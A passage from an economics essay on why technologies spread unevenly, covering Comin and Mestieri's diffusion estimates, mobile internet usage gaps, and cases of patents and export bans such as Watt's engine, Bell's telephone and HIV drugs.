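Intensity of use is whatever keeps a country's curve low after the equation has allowed for income, lags and shared trends. In the model it stands for things like taxes and barriers that keep firms from using a technology, but Comin and Mestieri do not measure any of those barriers. Bad schools, an unreliable power supply or a monopoly on phone lines would all show up as low intensity. Some of these also make a country poor in other ways, and some result from poverty. The model calculates how much poorer a country would be if its intensity were lower and nothing else changed, but it can't show that nothing else would change.

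Comin and Mestieri say they have not explained the divergence. They looked for some feature of the newer technologies that would make them harder for poor countries to use, such as needing more capital, and found nothing promising. Differences between countries did not offer an easy explanation either, because geography has not changed in 200 years and, by their reading, the quality of institutions has converged. In a 2014 presentation, they suggested that know-how is the most likely cause. People learn to use technologies productively by using them, and what they learn makes the next technology easier to take up. Countries that industrialised early would then pull further ahead with each new technology, even if everyone received it at the same time. The idea is plausible, since American manufacturers needed decades to learn how to design factories around electric motors, but the study does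 not test it.

Better evidence that technology raises income comes from single cases. Donaldson compared Indian districts that got a railway with places where officials planned lines but never built them, and found that the railway raised farm income by about 16%. No one can make that comparison across 139 countries and two centuries. The safest reading of Comin and Mestieri is that low use of technology and low income reinforced each other, and that the gap in use is large enough to matter a great deal for income.

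### Gaps in the data

Comin and Mestieri had data on 1,841 country-technology pairs and got usable estimates for about 65% of them. Most of the implausible estimates came from countries whose records begin after the early, curved part of the diffusion curve. The later part is nearly straight, and a straight line can't be used to estimate when a technology arrived. Only nine countries have data on all 25 technologies, and spindles, the oldest, have usable estimates for 23 countries. A country that never took up a technology has no curve to fit and is left out of the averages, which therefore probably make the poorest countries look better than they were.

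The choice of technologies also limits the result. The simulation treats the 25 technologies as representative of everything people invented in two centuries, but they leave out the factory steam engine, piped water, vaccines and improved seeds. Three of the 25 are kidney transplants, liver transplants and heart surgery, which few poor countries offered and which have only 16 to 24 usable estimates each.

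National totals also don't show who uses a technology. A country where one aluminium smelter takes most of the electricity can have the same total as one where every home has a little. *Bridging the Technological Divide* (2022), a World Bank book by Xavier Cirera, Diego Comin and Marcio Cruz, starts from the same finding that technologies arrived sooner but the gap in use widened, and argues for measuring technology inside firms. It uses surveys of firms in 11 countries, including South Korea, Poland, India, Kenya and Malawi. Its test is much stricter than whether a firm owns a computer. A firm counts as close to the frontier if, roughly, it uses digital technology for most of its functions, such as accounting and sales.

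In *AI Adoption in Developing Countries*, a background paper for the World Bank's 2026 report, the same three economists and Kyungmin Lee look for lessons in firms' adoption of earlier digital technologies. The older data show that a firm or a country can have a technology within a few years of its invention and still do little with it for decades. Counting the firms that have tried an AI tool would miss this, as counting countries with a telephone line would have. Surveys would have to record which tasks a firm does with AI, and how often.

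### Technologies since 1990

Comin and Mestieri's list stops at the internet. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo use nearly the same method on 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for patents. They add solar and wind power, electric cars, and 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks.

The lags kept shrinking, and the average for 4G, which dates from 2009, is two years. Fink and colleagues also find that differences between technologies on their own explain 58% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries 28%.

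Fink and colleagues' findings on intensity are more hopeful than Comin and Mestieri's. For technologies invented before 1990, they still find that intensity in developing economies falls with the year of invention, but by 0.29% a year rather than Comin and Mestieri's 0.50%. Their trend line falls from 52% of the level in advanced economies for a technology invented in 1820 to 33% for one invented in 1983. For technologies invented after 1990, intensity instead rises by 1.2% a year. Intensity in developing economies is 110% of the advanced level for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G. Fink and colleagues read this as a sign that digital technologies may be closing the gap.

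The data don't fully support that conclusion. All the post-1990 figures are for the three mobile networks, and for those the paper counts everyone who lives within reach of a signal. A farmer who lives beside a 4G mast but owns no phone counts as much as a student who streams video all day. The paper is therefore comparing access to the newer technologies with use of the older ones. If Comin and Mestieri had counted the people living near a telephone line instead of the telephones, the old gap might also have looked much smaller.

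For the three most recent digital technologies with data on equipment or users, the new estimates put intensity of use in the average country at 50% of the level in advanced countries for personal computers, 43% for mobile phones and 44% for the internet. The figures for renewable energy are higher, at 81% for solar power and 99% for wind, but usable estimates cover only 35 countries for solar and 32 for wind, and solar took an average of 56 years to arrive. As far as anyone has measured actual use, the newest technologies still follow the old pattern. Poor countries get them quickly but use them less, and mobile network coverage has spread much further than estimated use.

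## Why do the internet and smartphones still leave people out?

Mobile networks reach nearly everyone, but about 2 billion people still do not use the internet. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, are online in 2026 (ITU, 2026). Whether people are online depends most on their country's income.

| Group | Online | Offline |
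|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 93% | 7% |
| Low-income countries | 32% | 68% |
| Towns and cities | 82% | 18% |
| Countryside | 63% | 37% |
| Men | 79% | 21% |
| Women | 74% | 26% |
| Aged 15 to 24 | 86% | 14% |
| Everyone else | 74% | 26% |

People in low-income countries are about a third as likely to be online as people in high-income countries, and nearly ten times as likely to be offline. ITU's estimate of internet use in low-income countries rose from 23% to 32% in a year, but much of that rise may come from better data, because ITU revises its estimates for past years as new figures arrive.

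People in poor countries also use the internet less once they have it, as they did with earlier technologies. The average mobile broadband subscription carries 20 gigabytes of data a month in high-income countries and 3.4 gigabytes in low-income ones.

### Most people offline have a signal

About 3.4 billion people were not using mobile internet at the end of 2025, according to GSMA (2026), the trade association of mobile phone operators. About 3.1 billion of them had a mobile internet signal where they lived but did not use it (the usage gap), and the remaining 300 million or so had no signal (the coverage gap).

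GSMA counts more people as unconnected than ITU does, partly because it treats people as connected only if they use mobile internet on their own device. In 2024 another 9% of the world's population went online with a shared or borrowed phone, according to GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025), and some people use only a computer. GSMA's 3.1 billion also includes small children, because it covers the whole population.

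ITU's narrower count leads to the same conclusion. About 3% of people, or 250 million, live beyond the reach of a 3G network. Even if all of them are offline, about 1.75 billion of the 2 billion people offline, or nearly nine in ten, live within reach of one.

The gap between mobile internet coverage and use is widest in Africa. The share of people there without coverage fell from 41% in 2015 to 9% in 2024, while the share who have coverage but don't use it, known as the usage gap, grew by nearly 20 percentage points to 64%, according to GSMA data in TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. Operators extended coverage to about another third of Africans in those nine years, but the share using mobile internet on their own device rose by only about 12 points and is now 28%, according to GSMA's *Africa’s Digital Progress Accelerates, but 64% Usage Gap Shows Next Challenge* (2026).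 Fink and colleagues' intensity figures for 3G and 4G also count everyone in the usage gap.

In 2025 GSMA projected that the usage gap would take more than 30 years to close on current trends. Growth has since slowed. About 160 million people started using mobile internet in 2025, down 16% from 190 million in 2024, as use rose from 58% to 59% of the population. If use were following a logistic curve towards 100%, growth would have fallen by only about 1%. The larger fall could be an early sign that use will level off below 100%. It could also be noise, since more people started in 2024 than in either of the two years before.

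### Why people with a signal stay offline

In a 2024 survey, GSMA asked adults in 15 low- and middle-income countries about each step from owning a phone to using the internet for several things a day. The results for four of the countries show where people drop out.

| Share of adults | Own a phone | Know of mobile internet | Own a phone that can go online | Use mobile internet | Use it daily | Use it daily for three or more things |
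|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, urban | 92% | 83% | 54% | 44% | 30% | 16% |
| Ethiopia, rural | 70% | 55% | 26% | 15% | 6% | 3% |
| Nigeria, urban | 95% | 96% | 73% | 61% | 53% | 38% |
| Nigeria, rural | 90% | 78% | 39% | 28% | 23% | 8% |
| India, urban | 79% | 73% | 53% | 54% | 51% | 42% |
| India, rural | 78% | 67% | 49% | 47% | 45% | 35% |
| Mexico, urban | 93% | 98% | 81% | 87% | 82% | 73% |
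| Mexico, rural | 87% | 93% | 68% | 73% | 65% | 55% |

(Some people use the internet on a phone they do not own.)

Some people have never heard of mobile internet, including 48% of adults in rural Rwanda. But in most of the countries, the largest drop is between knowing about mobile internet and owning a phone that can use it. In rural Nigeria, 78% of adults know about it and 39% have such a phone. Most people who have one go online.

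Price is the obvious reason for the drop. The cheapest phone that could go online cost about $54 in the typical low- or middle-income country in 2024, just under 16% of average monthly income. For the poorest fifth of people in these countries, the cheapest such phone cost 44% of a month's income by the end of 2025, and in sub-Saharan Africa 76%. GSMA estimates that a $30 phone would be affordable for almost 1.6 billion more people and a $20 phone for about 2.2 billion. GSMA counts a phone as affordable if it costs less than a certain share of income, so these figures are an upper limit on how many people would go online.

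Phones are now getting more expensive, partly because of AI. Data centres need the same kinds of memory chip as phones, and GSMA blames their demand for a steep rise in component prices. Memory prices more than doubled over the two quarters to the first quarter of 2026, then rose another 80–90% in the second quarter, reaching at least 3.6 times their earlier level. Sales of phones under $100 have collapsed, and GSMA says that $20 and $30 phones are out of reach for now.

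GSMA has an interest in finding that handsets keep people offline, because its members sell data and it is campaigning for cheaper components. But its survey also found that the price of data holds back people who already have a phone. Users in Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal and Tanzania named data prices as their main reason for not using the internet more. ITU reports that a basic monthly package of mobile data costs 1.2% of average income in the median country worldwide and 6.1% in the median country on the UN's list of least developed countries. The usual target is 2%.

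Among people who knew of mobile internet but did not use it, a lack of literacy and digital skills was the second most common main reason, after price, and the most common in most of the Asian countries. In eight of the 15 countries, more of these people cited being unable to read than not knowing how to use a phone or get online. These rankings are rough because fewer than 100 people answered in some areas and each person could name only one main reason. Someone who can neither afford a phone nor read would still have trouble getting online if phones became cheaper.

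Few people named a lack of useful content, which includes content in their own language. That may understate the problem, since people who have never been online cannot easily judge what is missing. Wikipedia has about seven million articles in English and fewer than 200,000 in Hindi, although Hindi has several hundred million speakers. Someone who reads only Hindi can therefore find far less on the same phone than an English reader can.

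### Women and phones

In low- and middle-income countries, 810 million women do not use mobile internet, compared with 595 million men, according to GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026). Women are 12% less likely than men to use it. They are also 13% less likely to own a smartphone, a gap that barely changed in 2025, according to GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026).

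Women in these countries have less income and schooling than men on average, so price and literacy keep more of them offline. But GSMA found that even women with the same education, income, literacy and employment as men were less likely to use mobile internet, which it attributes to discrimination and social norms. Family disapproval is a particular barrier in Pakistan, especially for women and in the countryside. Cheaper phones will not get a woman online if her family objects to her having one. If she borrows a relative's phone, she will probably use it less often and for fewer things than she would her own.

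### Unequal among people who are online

Even among people who have internet access, the first level of the digital divide, the quality of that access varies. Alexander van Deursen and Jan van Dijk surveyed people in the Netherlands, where almost everyone is online, for a 2019 paper on what they call material access. People differed in how many kinds of device they had and in whether they could keep paying for repairs, software and subscriptions. These differences went with differences in skill, in what people did online and in what they got out of it. The gap is starker in sub-Saharan Africa, where as many as 60% of people using mobile internet do so on a basic phone or a 3G smartphone and may lose their connection when operators shut down older networks.

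People with similar internet access vary widely in how well they can use it. For *Second-Level Digital Divide* (2002), the sociologist Eszter Hargittai asked 54 internet users from New Jersey to find several things online, such as tax forms. Some finished a task in seconds, while others took many minutes or gave up. Older people did worse and more experienced users did better, but men and women differed little. The sample was small and search engines have improved since, so the exact times matter less than the method. Hargittai tested people's skills directly instead of asking them to rate themselves, as most surveys do.

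GSMA's figures show a similar spread in use. Among smartphone owners in Bangladesh, 95% in towns and 85% in the countryside use mobile internet, but only 81% and 68% use it every day for three or more activities. Van Deursen and Helsper found that the internet did more for people of higher status, but their finding relies on what users reported. Measuring how a connection affects income requires comparing people who have one with similar people who don't.

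### What a connection did for fishermen and for jobs

*The Digital Provide*, a 2007 paper by the economist Robert Jensen, compares sardine fishing in Kerala, in south-west India, before and after mobile phone service reached the coast. Before then, crews sold their fish at their home beach without knowing prices elsewhere. One morning in January 1997, 11 boats at one beach dumped their catch because no buyers were left, while 27 buyers at markets within 15 km had not found enough fish.

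Phone companies covered the coast in stages between 1997 and 2001, so Jensen could compare stretches that had a signal with stretches that didn't yet have one. He collected weekly data on 300 boats and 15 beach markets. Crews had been throwing away 5–8% of their catch, but once they could phone ahead from the sea, this waste almost disappeared. Prices at different beaches became similar. Fishermen's profits rose by about 8%, and shoppers paid about 4% less. Boats without a phone also benefited from fewer local gluts, though they gained less.

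The fishermen were well placed to profit from these ordinary voice calls because they already had boats that could reach several markets and a product that spoiled within hours. But phones hurt some boat builders. In a later paper on the same coast, Jensen and Nolan Miller found that phones helped fishermen learn about better builders elsewhere, so those builders grew and worse ones went out of business.

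The best-known study of the internet itself is *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, by Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen (2019). Undersea cables landed on African coasts at different dates around 2010, and land cables carried the faster service inland to places near them. Using surveys from 12 countries, Hjort and Poulsen compared changes in employment in those places with changes further away. Employment rose by 3% to 13% more near the land cables, depending on the survey. Most of the new jobs were skilled, but less educated people also became more likely to have work.

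David Roodman reanalysed the data in 2024 and argues that the result does not hold. Some places were mapped in the wrong location, and most of the surveys recorded where people lived too imprecisely to tell reliably who was inside the narrow zone that counted as connected. These errors can put many people in the wrong group, which makes the comparison a poor measure of the cables' effect. His criticism weakens the case that fast internet created jobs on that scale, but it doesn't show that fast internet created none.

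Other evidence supports the original paper. Kalvin Bahia, an economist at GSMA, and colleagues followed Nigerian households from 2010 to 2016 as mobile broadband spread. Households in newly covered areas spent more and fewer were poor, mostly because of gains in the countryside. More women also found work. Coverage raised average rural spending even though most rural Nigerians were still not using mobile internet in 2024. A few users may have gained a lot, or their extra spending may have helped their neighbours.

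### How India's data became cheap

Prices that keep people offline can fall quickly, as they did in India. In September 2016 Reliance Industries, an oil-refining and retail group, launched Jio, a mobile network built for 4G. Jio gave customers free calls and data until the end of March 2017. It signed up 100 million customers in under six months, and its rivals had to cut their prices.

India's telecoms regulator put the average cost of a gigabyte at about 270 rupees in 2014 and about 12 rupees in 2018. Over the same four years, the number of mobile data subscribers rose from about 280 million to 580 million. Average use per subscriber rose far more, from about a quarter of a gigabyte a month to more than 7 GB. Some of the new subscribers would have gone online anyway as 4G phones got cheaper.

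Reliance could afford to give data away because it had profits from other businesses. Several competitors could not keep up and merged, sold out or went bankrupt. By the end of the 2010s India had three large private operators, down from about a dozen. They have raised prices several times since late 2019, though data remains far cheaper than in 2014.

Cheap data did not bring everyone online. Eight years after Jio's launch, 47% of adults in rural India and 54% in urban India used mobile internet. Indians who knew about mobile internet but did not use it most often gave poor literacy or digital skills as the reason.

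### Who earned the income

Most of the income from the internet went to firms in two countries. The United Nations Conference on Trade and Development's *Digital Economy Report 2019* found that American and Chinese companies made up 90% of the market value of the 70 largest digital platforms, European companies 4%, and African and Latin American companies together 1%. Market value reflects the profits investors expect. Seven firms accounted for two thirds of the total: Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Google, Facebook, Tencent and Alibaba.

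Making the devices brought in much less money than owning the design. Kenneth Kraemer, Greg Linden and Jason Dedrick traced where the price of an iPhone 4 went in 2010. Apple kept about 58%, before costs such as research and marketing. Workers in China, where factories assembled the phone, received less than 2%.

Advertisers pay more to reach users who have more money to spend. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook earned about $68 per user in the United States and Canada and about $5.50 per user in Asia and the Pacific. A company that earns twelve times as much from one user as from another has less reason to spend money on supporting the second user's language or keeping that user safe, much as seed companies went first to the farmers who would pay most.

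India's cheap data fits the same pattern. In 2020 Reliance sold about a third of Jio's parent company to outside investors for roughly $20 billion. Facebook bought almost 10% and Google almost 8%, so the two American companies that earn the most from online advertising now own part of the network that brought many Indians online.

Income figures don't count the value people get from free services. For *The Digital Welfare of Nations* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked nearly 40,000 people in 13 countries how much they would have to be paid to give up services such as Facebook and Google search for a while, and paid some of them to do it. Ten services together were worth more than $2.5 trillion a year to people in those countries, about 6% of their combined GDP. Relative to income, the services were worth more to poorer people and to people in poorer countries. The benefits of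 free services may therefore be spread more evenly than the profits, at least among people who are online, the only people the study sampled.

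## How much of the past unevenness was organised by owners and governments?

Nobody planned most of the obstacles that slowed the spread of steam, electricity and the internet. Coal was expensive in Cornwall because ships had to bring it from Wales, and American power companies avoided farms because three customers per mile could not cover the cost of the line. But people also limit the spread of technologies on purpose. A patent holder can stop others from making a machine, and a government can ban its export.

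Limits of this kind are organised scarcity. One way to recognise them is to imagine that enforcement stopped and nothing else changed. American farms without electricity in 1930 would still have lacked it, because their shortage came from cost. But if a patent stops a factory from making a medicine it could make cheaply, more patients would get the medicine as soon as the patent lapsed. Many shortages come from both cost and enforcement.

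The American economist Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921) that business owners run factories below capacity to keep prices up, and that governments help them. He called this the "conscientious withdrawal of efficiency", a phrase he borrowed from the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical trade union, which used it for workers who deliberately worked slowly to win better pay. He was writing just after the First World War, when plants stood idle while people lacked food, clothing and fuel. He did not think the practice was always wrong, because he believed that business would collapse without some of it. Economists more often use the term "artificial scarcity", usually for things like software and music, which sellers could copy for everyone at almost no cost.

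Veblen's phrase is too broad, since it also covers a factory that cuts back because it would lose money on every extra coat. Scarcity is organised only when an owner holds back coats that would cover their cost, to protect the price of the rest.

### What a monopoly price does to reach

Suppose that 100 people each want at most one unit of a product that costs 10 to supply. They value it differently, and the number who buy at a price p is

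q = 100 − p

If several sellers compete, they push the price down to 10 and 90 people buy. The other 10 people don't buy because they value the product at less than it costs.

Suppose a product costs 10 to supply and 100 − p people will buy it at price p. A single seller who charges everyone the same price earns a profit of (p − 10) × (100 − p). Profit is highest at a price of 55, when 45 people buy and the seller earns 2,025. To attract a 46th buyer, the seller would have to cut the price to 54 for everyone, gaining 44 from the new buyer but losing 1 from each of the other 45. So 45 people who would pay more than the product costs to supply go without it.

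A seller who can charge people different prices will serve some of them.

| Pricing | Buyers | Seller's profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing sellers, everyone pays 10 | 90 | 0 | 4,050 |
| One seller, everyone pays 55 | 45 | 2,025 | 1,013 |
| One seller, some pay 70 and some pay 40 | 60 | 2,700 | 900 |
| One seller, everyone pays exactly what it is worth to them | 90 | 4,050 | 0 |

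(A buyer's gain is what the product is worth to them minus what they pay.)

With two prices, the most profitable pair is 70 and 40, and 60 people buy. With nine prices, 81 buy. A seller who knew exactly what the product was worth to each person could sell to all 90, as many as under competition, and keep the entire gain, leaving buyers no better off than without the product.

To charge this way, the seller has to tell buyers apart, for instance by country or by how much they use the product. The seller also has to stop people who pay 40 from reselling to people who would pay 70, and the people paying 70 have to accept the higher price. If voters in a rich country see a lower price abroad and demand it too, a company may earn more by not selling to the poor country.

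### Watt's royalty and the engineers he blocked

James Watt and his business partner, the manufacturer Matthew Boulton, charged each mine a different price for using their steam engine. In 1775 Parliament had extended Watt's 1769 patent on the separate condenser to 1800. The partners supplied drawings, supervision and a few key parts at cost, then charged a yearly royalty of a third of what the mine saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine. William Pole's *Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844) records that a committee ran trials on two older engines at Poldice mine in Cornwall in 1778 to set a baseline for this comparison.

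Suppose a Newcomen engine would have burned £1,000 of coal a year and Watt's burned £400. The mine paid a third of the £600 saving, or £200, as a royalty and kept the other £400. A mine next to a coalfield saved little and so paid little. The royalty put off only mines where the whole saving would have covered the cost of a new engine but two thirds of it would not. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) reports that Boulton and Watt put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801.

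Cornish mine owners came to hate the royalty they paid Boulton and Watt. It was highest in winter, when mines had the most water to pump and produced the least ore, and owners learned what they owed only when it was due. Boulton and Watt also refused to license the mines' engineers, who wanted to improve the engine. In 1781 Jonathan Hornblower built an engine that used the same steam in two cylinders in turn, but it needed a condenser, which Watt's patent covered, and the partners obstructed his work. Some mines put up unlicensed engines, but the courts upheld the patent in 1799.

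In *Against Intellectual Monopoly* (2008), the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine argue that James Watt's steam engine patent may have set back the industrial revolution by a decade or two. They say that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year under Watt's patents and more than 4,000 a year over the next 30 years. Kanefsky's horsepower totals give the same two averages for 1760–1800 and 1800–30, so the earlier one seems to include nine years before Watt had a patent. By his totals, steam power grew by 5.0% a year in the earlier period and 5.2% in the later one, so Britain added more horsepower after 1800 mostly because it started with more. The patent may still have slowed growth, but the jump from 750 to 4,000 is not evidence that it did.

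George Selgin and John Turner (2006) objected in *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist* that an earlier version of the argument distorted the historical record, and in *Watt, Again?* they found many of the same faults in the book. The main dispute is over high-pressure steam, which developed only after the patent expired. In *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, Selgin and Turner (2011) blame the delay largely on a common belief that high-pressure engines were too dangerous, and suggest that the patent may even have hastened their development. That is plausible, since a high-pressure engine can work without a condenser by releasing its steam into the air, which gave engineers like Richard Trevithick a way round Watt's patent.

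The patent's scope is also disputed. Nuvolari reads it as covering every engine that used a separate condenser or was driven by steam itself. According to Organizations and Markets' *Intellectual Steam* (2010), Selgin and Turner argue that the law did not allow patents on general ideas, so Watt owned only the condenser. Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?*, uses new archive material to show that the partners were reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license. The economist Frederic Scherer, who generally favours patents, concluded in 1986 that their refusal to license clearly slowed improvements. Bottomley and Scherer can both be right if the partners refused for years and then gave way.

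The end of the patent did not by itself improve Cornwall's engines. Mine owners were so pleased to stop paying royalties that they neglected the engines until 1811, when a group of mine managers started a monthly report, *Lean's Engine Reporter*. It published each engine's design and how much water it raised per bushel of coal. At about the same time, Trevithick put up a high-pressure pumping engine, which he did not patent and let others copy. Between the early 1820s and 1844, the amount of water the average engine could raise by one foot per bushel of coal grew from 28 million pounds to over 50 million, and the best engines passed 100 million.

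Nuvolari thinks that Cornish engineers shared their designs partly because of their experience with Watt. They took out only 14 of the 873 British steam-engine patents between 1750 and 1852. But Cornwall also had unusual reasons to share. Investors owned parts of several mines, so they gained when all the engines improved. Engineers worked from job to job, and a good published result brought them the next one. Nobody understood the theory well enough to predict which design would work, so other people's results were valuable.

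Cornwall settled on Watt's single-cylinder design with high-pressure steam, which weakens Boldrin and Levine's claim that Hornblower's two-cylinder engine, not Watt's, was the basis of later progress. Watt's patent probably delayed better engines in Cornish mines by some years. It can't have done much to keep steam out of the rest of the economy, where water power was still cheap.

### Britain's bans on leaving and exporting

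Britain also tried to keep its new machines and the people who understood them at home. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) counts ten major laws for this purpose between 1695 and 1799. From 1749 it was a crime to entice a worker in any British manufacture to emigrate. Other laws banned the export of textile machinery and of equipment for making metal goods, paper, glass, pottery and leather. An Irish law of 1785 set a £500 fine and a year in prison for enticing a textile worker abroad.

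According to *On the Exportation of Machinery*, a chapter of the mathematician Charles Babbage's 1832 book, the official reason for the British ban on exporting machinery was fear that foreigners would use the machines to compete with British manufacturers. Babbage objected that the ban sacrificed the interests of machine makers to those of machine users.

Britain's bans on exporting machinery and on workers leaving were often evaded. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, concludes that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time. Smugglers shipped heavy machinery through major ports and could buy insurance against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post on Jeremy's research. Samuel Mearbeck reached Boston with his cutlery tools, and Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, came back from Britain with the design of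 the power loom in about 1811. Parliament let workers leave from 1824 but controlled machinery exports until 1843.

The dates when machines first appeared abroad give a rough idea of what the bans achieved. Clark (2002), in *The Spread of the Industrial Revolution, 1860-2000*, lists the earliest uses he could find.

| Machine | Britain | France | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny | 1768 | 1772 | 1782 | 1775 |
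| Water frame | 1769 | 1779 | 1783 | 1789 |
| Spinning mule | 1779 | 1800 | 1799 | 1789 |
| Steam railway | 1825 | 1832 | 1835 | 1830 |

The three spinning machines, which Britain tried to keep at home, took an average of 13 years to reach these countries. The railway, which came after workers were free to emigrate, took an average of seven. If the bans caused the whole difference, they delayed the machines by about six years. Their effect was probably smaller, because wars and slower travel also held up the earlier machines. Clark says the effect of the bans is not known.

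The laws on workers may have done more than the laws on machines. In 1783 a spinning mule reached Philadelphia, but Joseph Hague could not assemble it, even though he had already built a jenny there. Foreign manufacturers needed people who knew the machines and went to some trouble to recruit them. By one estimate, up to 1,400 British artisans were working in France by 1824. Thousands more went to the continent between 1815 and 1870, according to the Society for the Study of Labour History's notice of *Artisans Abroad*, a 2023 book by Fabrice Bensimon.

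Once the controls ended, British companies sold know-how along with their machines. Platts, a Lancashire firm that made cotton machinery, exported at least half of its output between 1845 and 1870. Such firms provided technical advice, as well as managers and skilled workers to train local staff, and sometimes let customers try machines before paying.

### American telephones before and after 1894

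Bell's telephone patents are the clearest example of a control that affected how many people had a technology. Alexander Graham Bell received his two main American patents in 1876 and 1877, and each ran for 17 years. His company leased telephones instead of selling them and sued hundreds of rivals. Western Union, the telegraph company, gave up its telephone business in an 1879 settlement in return for a fifth of Bell's rental income.

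Americans had about 156,000 telephones in 1885 and 266,000 in 1893, or 4 for every 1,000 people. The main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and by 1907 the country had 6.1 million telephones, about 70 for every 1,000 people. The number of telephones grew by an average of about 7% a year in the eight years before the first patent expired and about 25% a year from then until 1907. In 1893, the slow growth could have been mistaken for an S-curve nearing its ceiling.

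Thousands of new companies and farmers' cooperatives started telephone service, many in small towns and farming districts that Bell had passed over. Some farmers ran their lines along fence wire. In 1920 about 39% of American farms had a telephone, several times the share that had mains electricity in 1930. By 1907 the newcomers owned almost half the country's telephones. Bell's own total had also grown nearly twelvefold, as it cut prices and built lines to keep up. It could evidently have served far more people before 1894 than it had chosen to.

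Equipment also improved in those years, and farm incomes rose from the late 1890s. But growth picked up in 1895, when the economy was still depressed, so general prosperity does not explain the start of the boom. Sweden is a useful comparison because Bell had no patent there. Lars Magnus Ericsson's workshop was free to copy and improve his telephones, and by the mid-1880s Stockholm had one of the densest telephone networks in the world.

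Competition also left customers on separate networks, because Bell refused to connect its own customers to the newcomers' lines. A shop in a town with two telephone companies might therefore pay for two telephones. Bell later bought many of its rivals, and in 1913 it promised the government that it would limit such purchases and connect independent companies to its long-distance lines.

### HIV drugs after 2001

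From 1996, doctors in rich countries could keep people with HIV alive by giving them three drugs together, for more than $10,000 a year per patient. Most people with HIV lived in Africa, and almost none of them got the drugs. In 2000 the patent holders began to offer some African governments a price nearer $1,000. In February 2001 Cipla, an Indian drug maker, offered the three-drug combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for about $350 a year. It could do this because Indian law at the time allowed patents on the process of making a medicine but not on the medicine itself. By 2008 competition between Indian makers had brought the lowest price below $100.

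If the drugs could sell for $350, most of the old price was not the cost of making them, so the companies could in principle have charged poor countries a low price all along. But they worried that cheap pills would end up back in rich countries, and that patients there would ask why they were paying 30 times as much.

Cheap drugs did not reach many people straight away, because $350 was still more than half of an average year's income in sub-Saharan Africa. In 2003, two years after Cipla's offer, only about 100,000 people in the region were on treatment, but by the end of 2007 about 2 million were. Most of that increase followed the creation of the Global Fund, an international body that pays for the treatment of AIDS and other diseases, and of PEPFAR, an American programme that began with $15 billion for five years. Neither the price cut nor the aid would have achieved much alone. At $10,000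 a patient, PEPFAR's $3 billion a year would have bought drugs for 300,000 people and left nothing for clinics or nurses. At $350, drugs for 2 million people cost $700 million.

Patents may not have been the main barrier to HIV treatment in Africa. In 2001 Amir Attaran and Lee Gillespie-White checked the patents on 15 HIV drugs in 53 African countries. Companies had patented only three of the drugs in the typical country, and in many countries they had patented none. Attaran and Gillespie-White concluded that poverty and, above all, a lack of aid kept people from treatment. But companies had patented most of the drugs in South Africa, which had more people with HIV than any other country. Countries without patents also needed someone to make the drugs, and only a few countries had both the factories and laws that allowed copying.

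Governments limited access as well. The maker of nevirapine, a drug that cuts the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby, was willing to give it to South Africa for free. But President Thabo Mbeki's government, which doubted the standard science on AIDS, restricted it to a few pilot sites until the Constitutional Court ordered a wider programme in 2002. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the government's delays in providing this and other HIV drugs caused more than 330,000 deaths.

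### What exclusive rights pay for

Defenders of patents would object to comparing 45 buyers with 90, because someone has to invent the product first. Suppose that inventing it costs 1,500. If competitors can copy it at once and sell it at 10, the inventor never recovers that money, so nobody invents it. With a patent, the inventor earns 2,025 as a monopolist, so the invention goes ahead and 45 people buy the product. The other 45 have to wait until the patent expires and the price falls to 10.

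The argument is sound, but it doesn't justify every patent. In the example, a price of about 32 would also have recovered the 1,500, and 68 people would have bought. The timing of the inventor's work also matters. Watt had his idea in 1764 or 1765, before he had any patent, so the 1775 extension cannot have been the reason he had it. It may have been why Boulton paid to develop it. The Hopkin Thomas Project's *Capital and Labour* explains that Watt's first backer, John Roebuck, had failed, and that the original patent had eight years left, some of which Watt might have needed for experiments. Boldrin and Levine answer that the firm had broken even by 1783, by one estimate, so 17 more years of royalties were a gift. But an investor in 1775 could not have known when the engine would become profitable.

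The Cornish engineers show that people will improve a machine without patents when they have other reasons to. But they were improving an engine that Watt had already designed and sold under a patent, so their example doesn't show that anyone would have paid to develop the original engine without one.

The case for patents is strongest for medicines, because testing a drug is expensive and copying a pill is cheap. But drug makers earned nearly all of their income from HIV drugs in rich countries. High prices in Africa kept many people from treatment and paid for very little research, because Africa accounted for only about 1% of the world's spending on medicines.

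Some controls are meant to protect safety or security rather than to reward inventors, and these can be justified even though they still keep people out. Early high-pressure boilers did explode, so a government that had licensed them strictly in 1800 would have had a good reason for slowing the spread of steam. Few people object to limits on the sale of equipment that can enrich uranium for bombs, and governments now defend limits on AI chip exports in similar terms. But safety or security can easily become a cover for other aims. The British bans denied machines to France, with which Britain was often at war, but they also protected British manufacturers from competition.

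### Control, poverty and missing complements

Ending a control widens access only if people have everything else they need to use the product. If the product in the example of 100 possible buyers ran on electricity, and only the 30 people who value it most had electricity at home, a monopolist would charge 70 and sell to all 30. Competition would cut the price to 10, saving each of them 60, but nobody new could use the product. If everyone had electricity, competition would double the number of buyers from 45 to 90.

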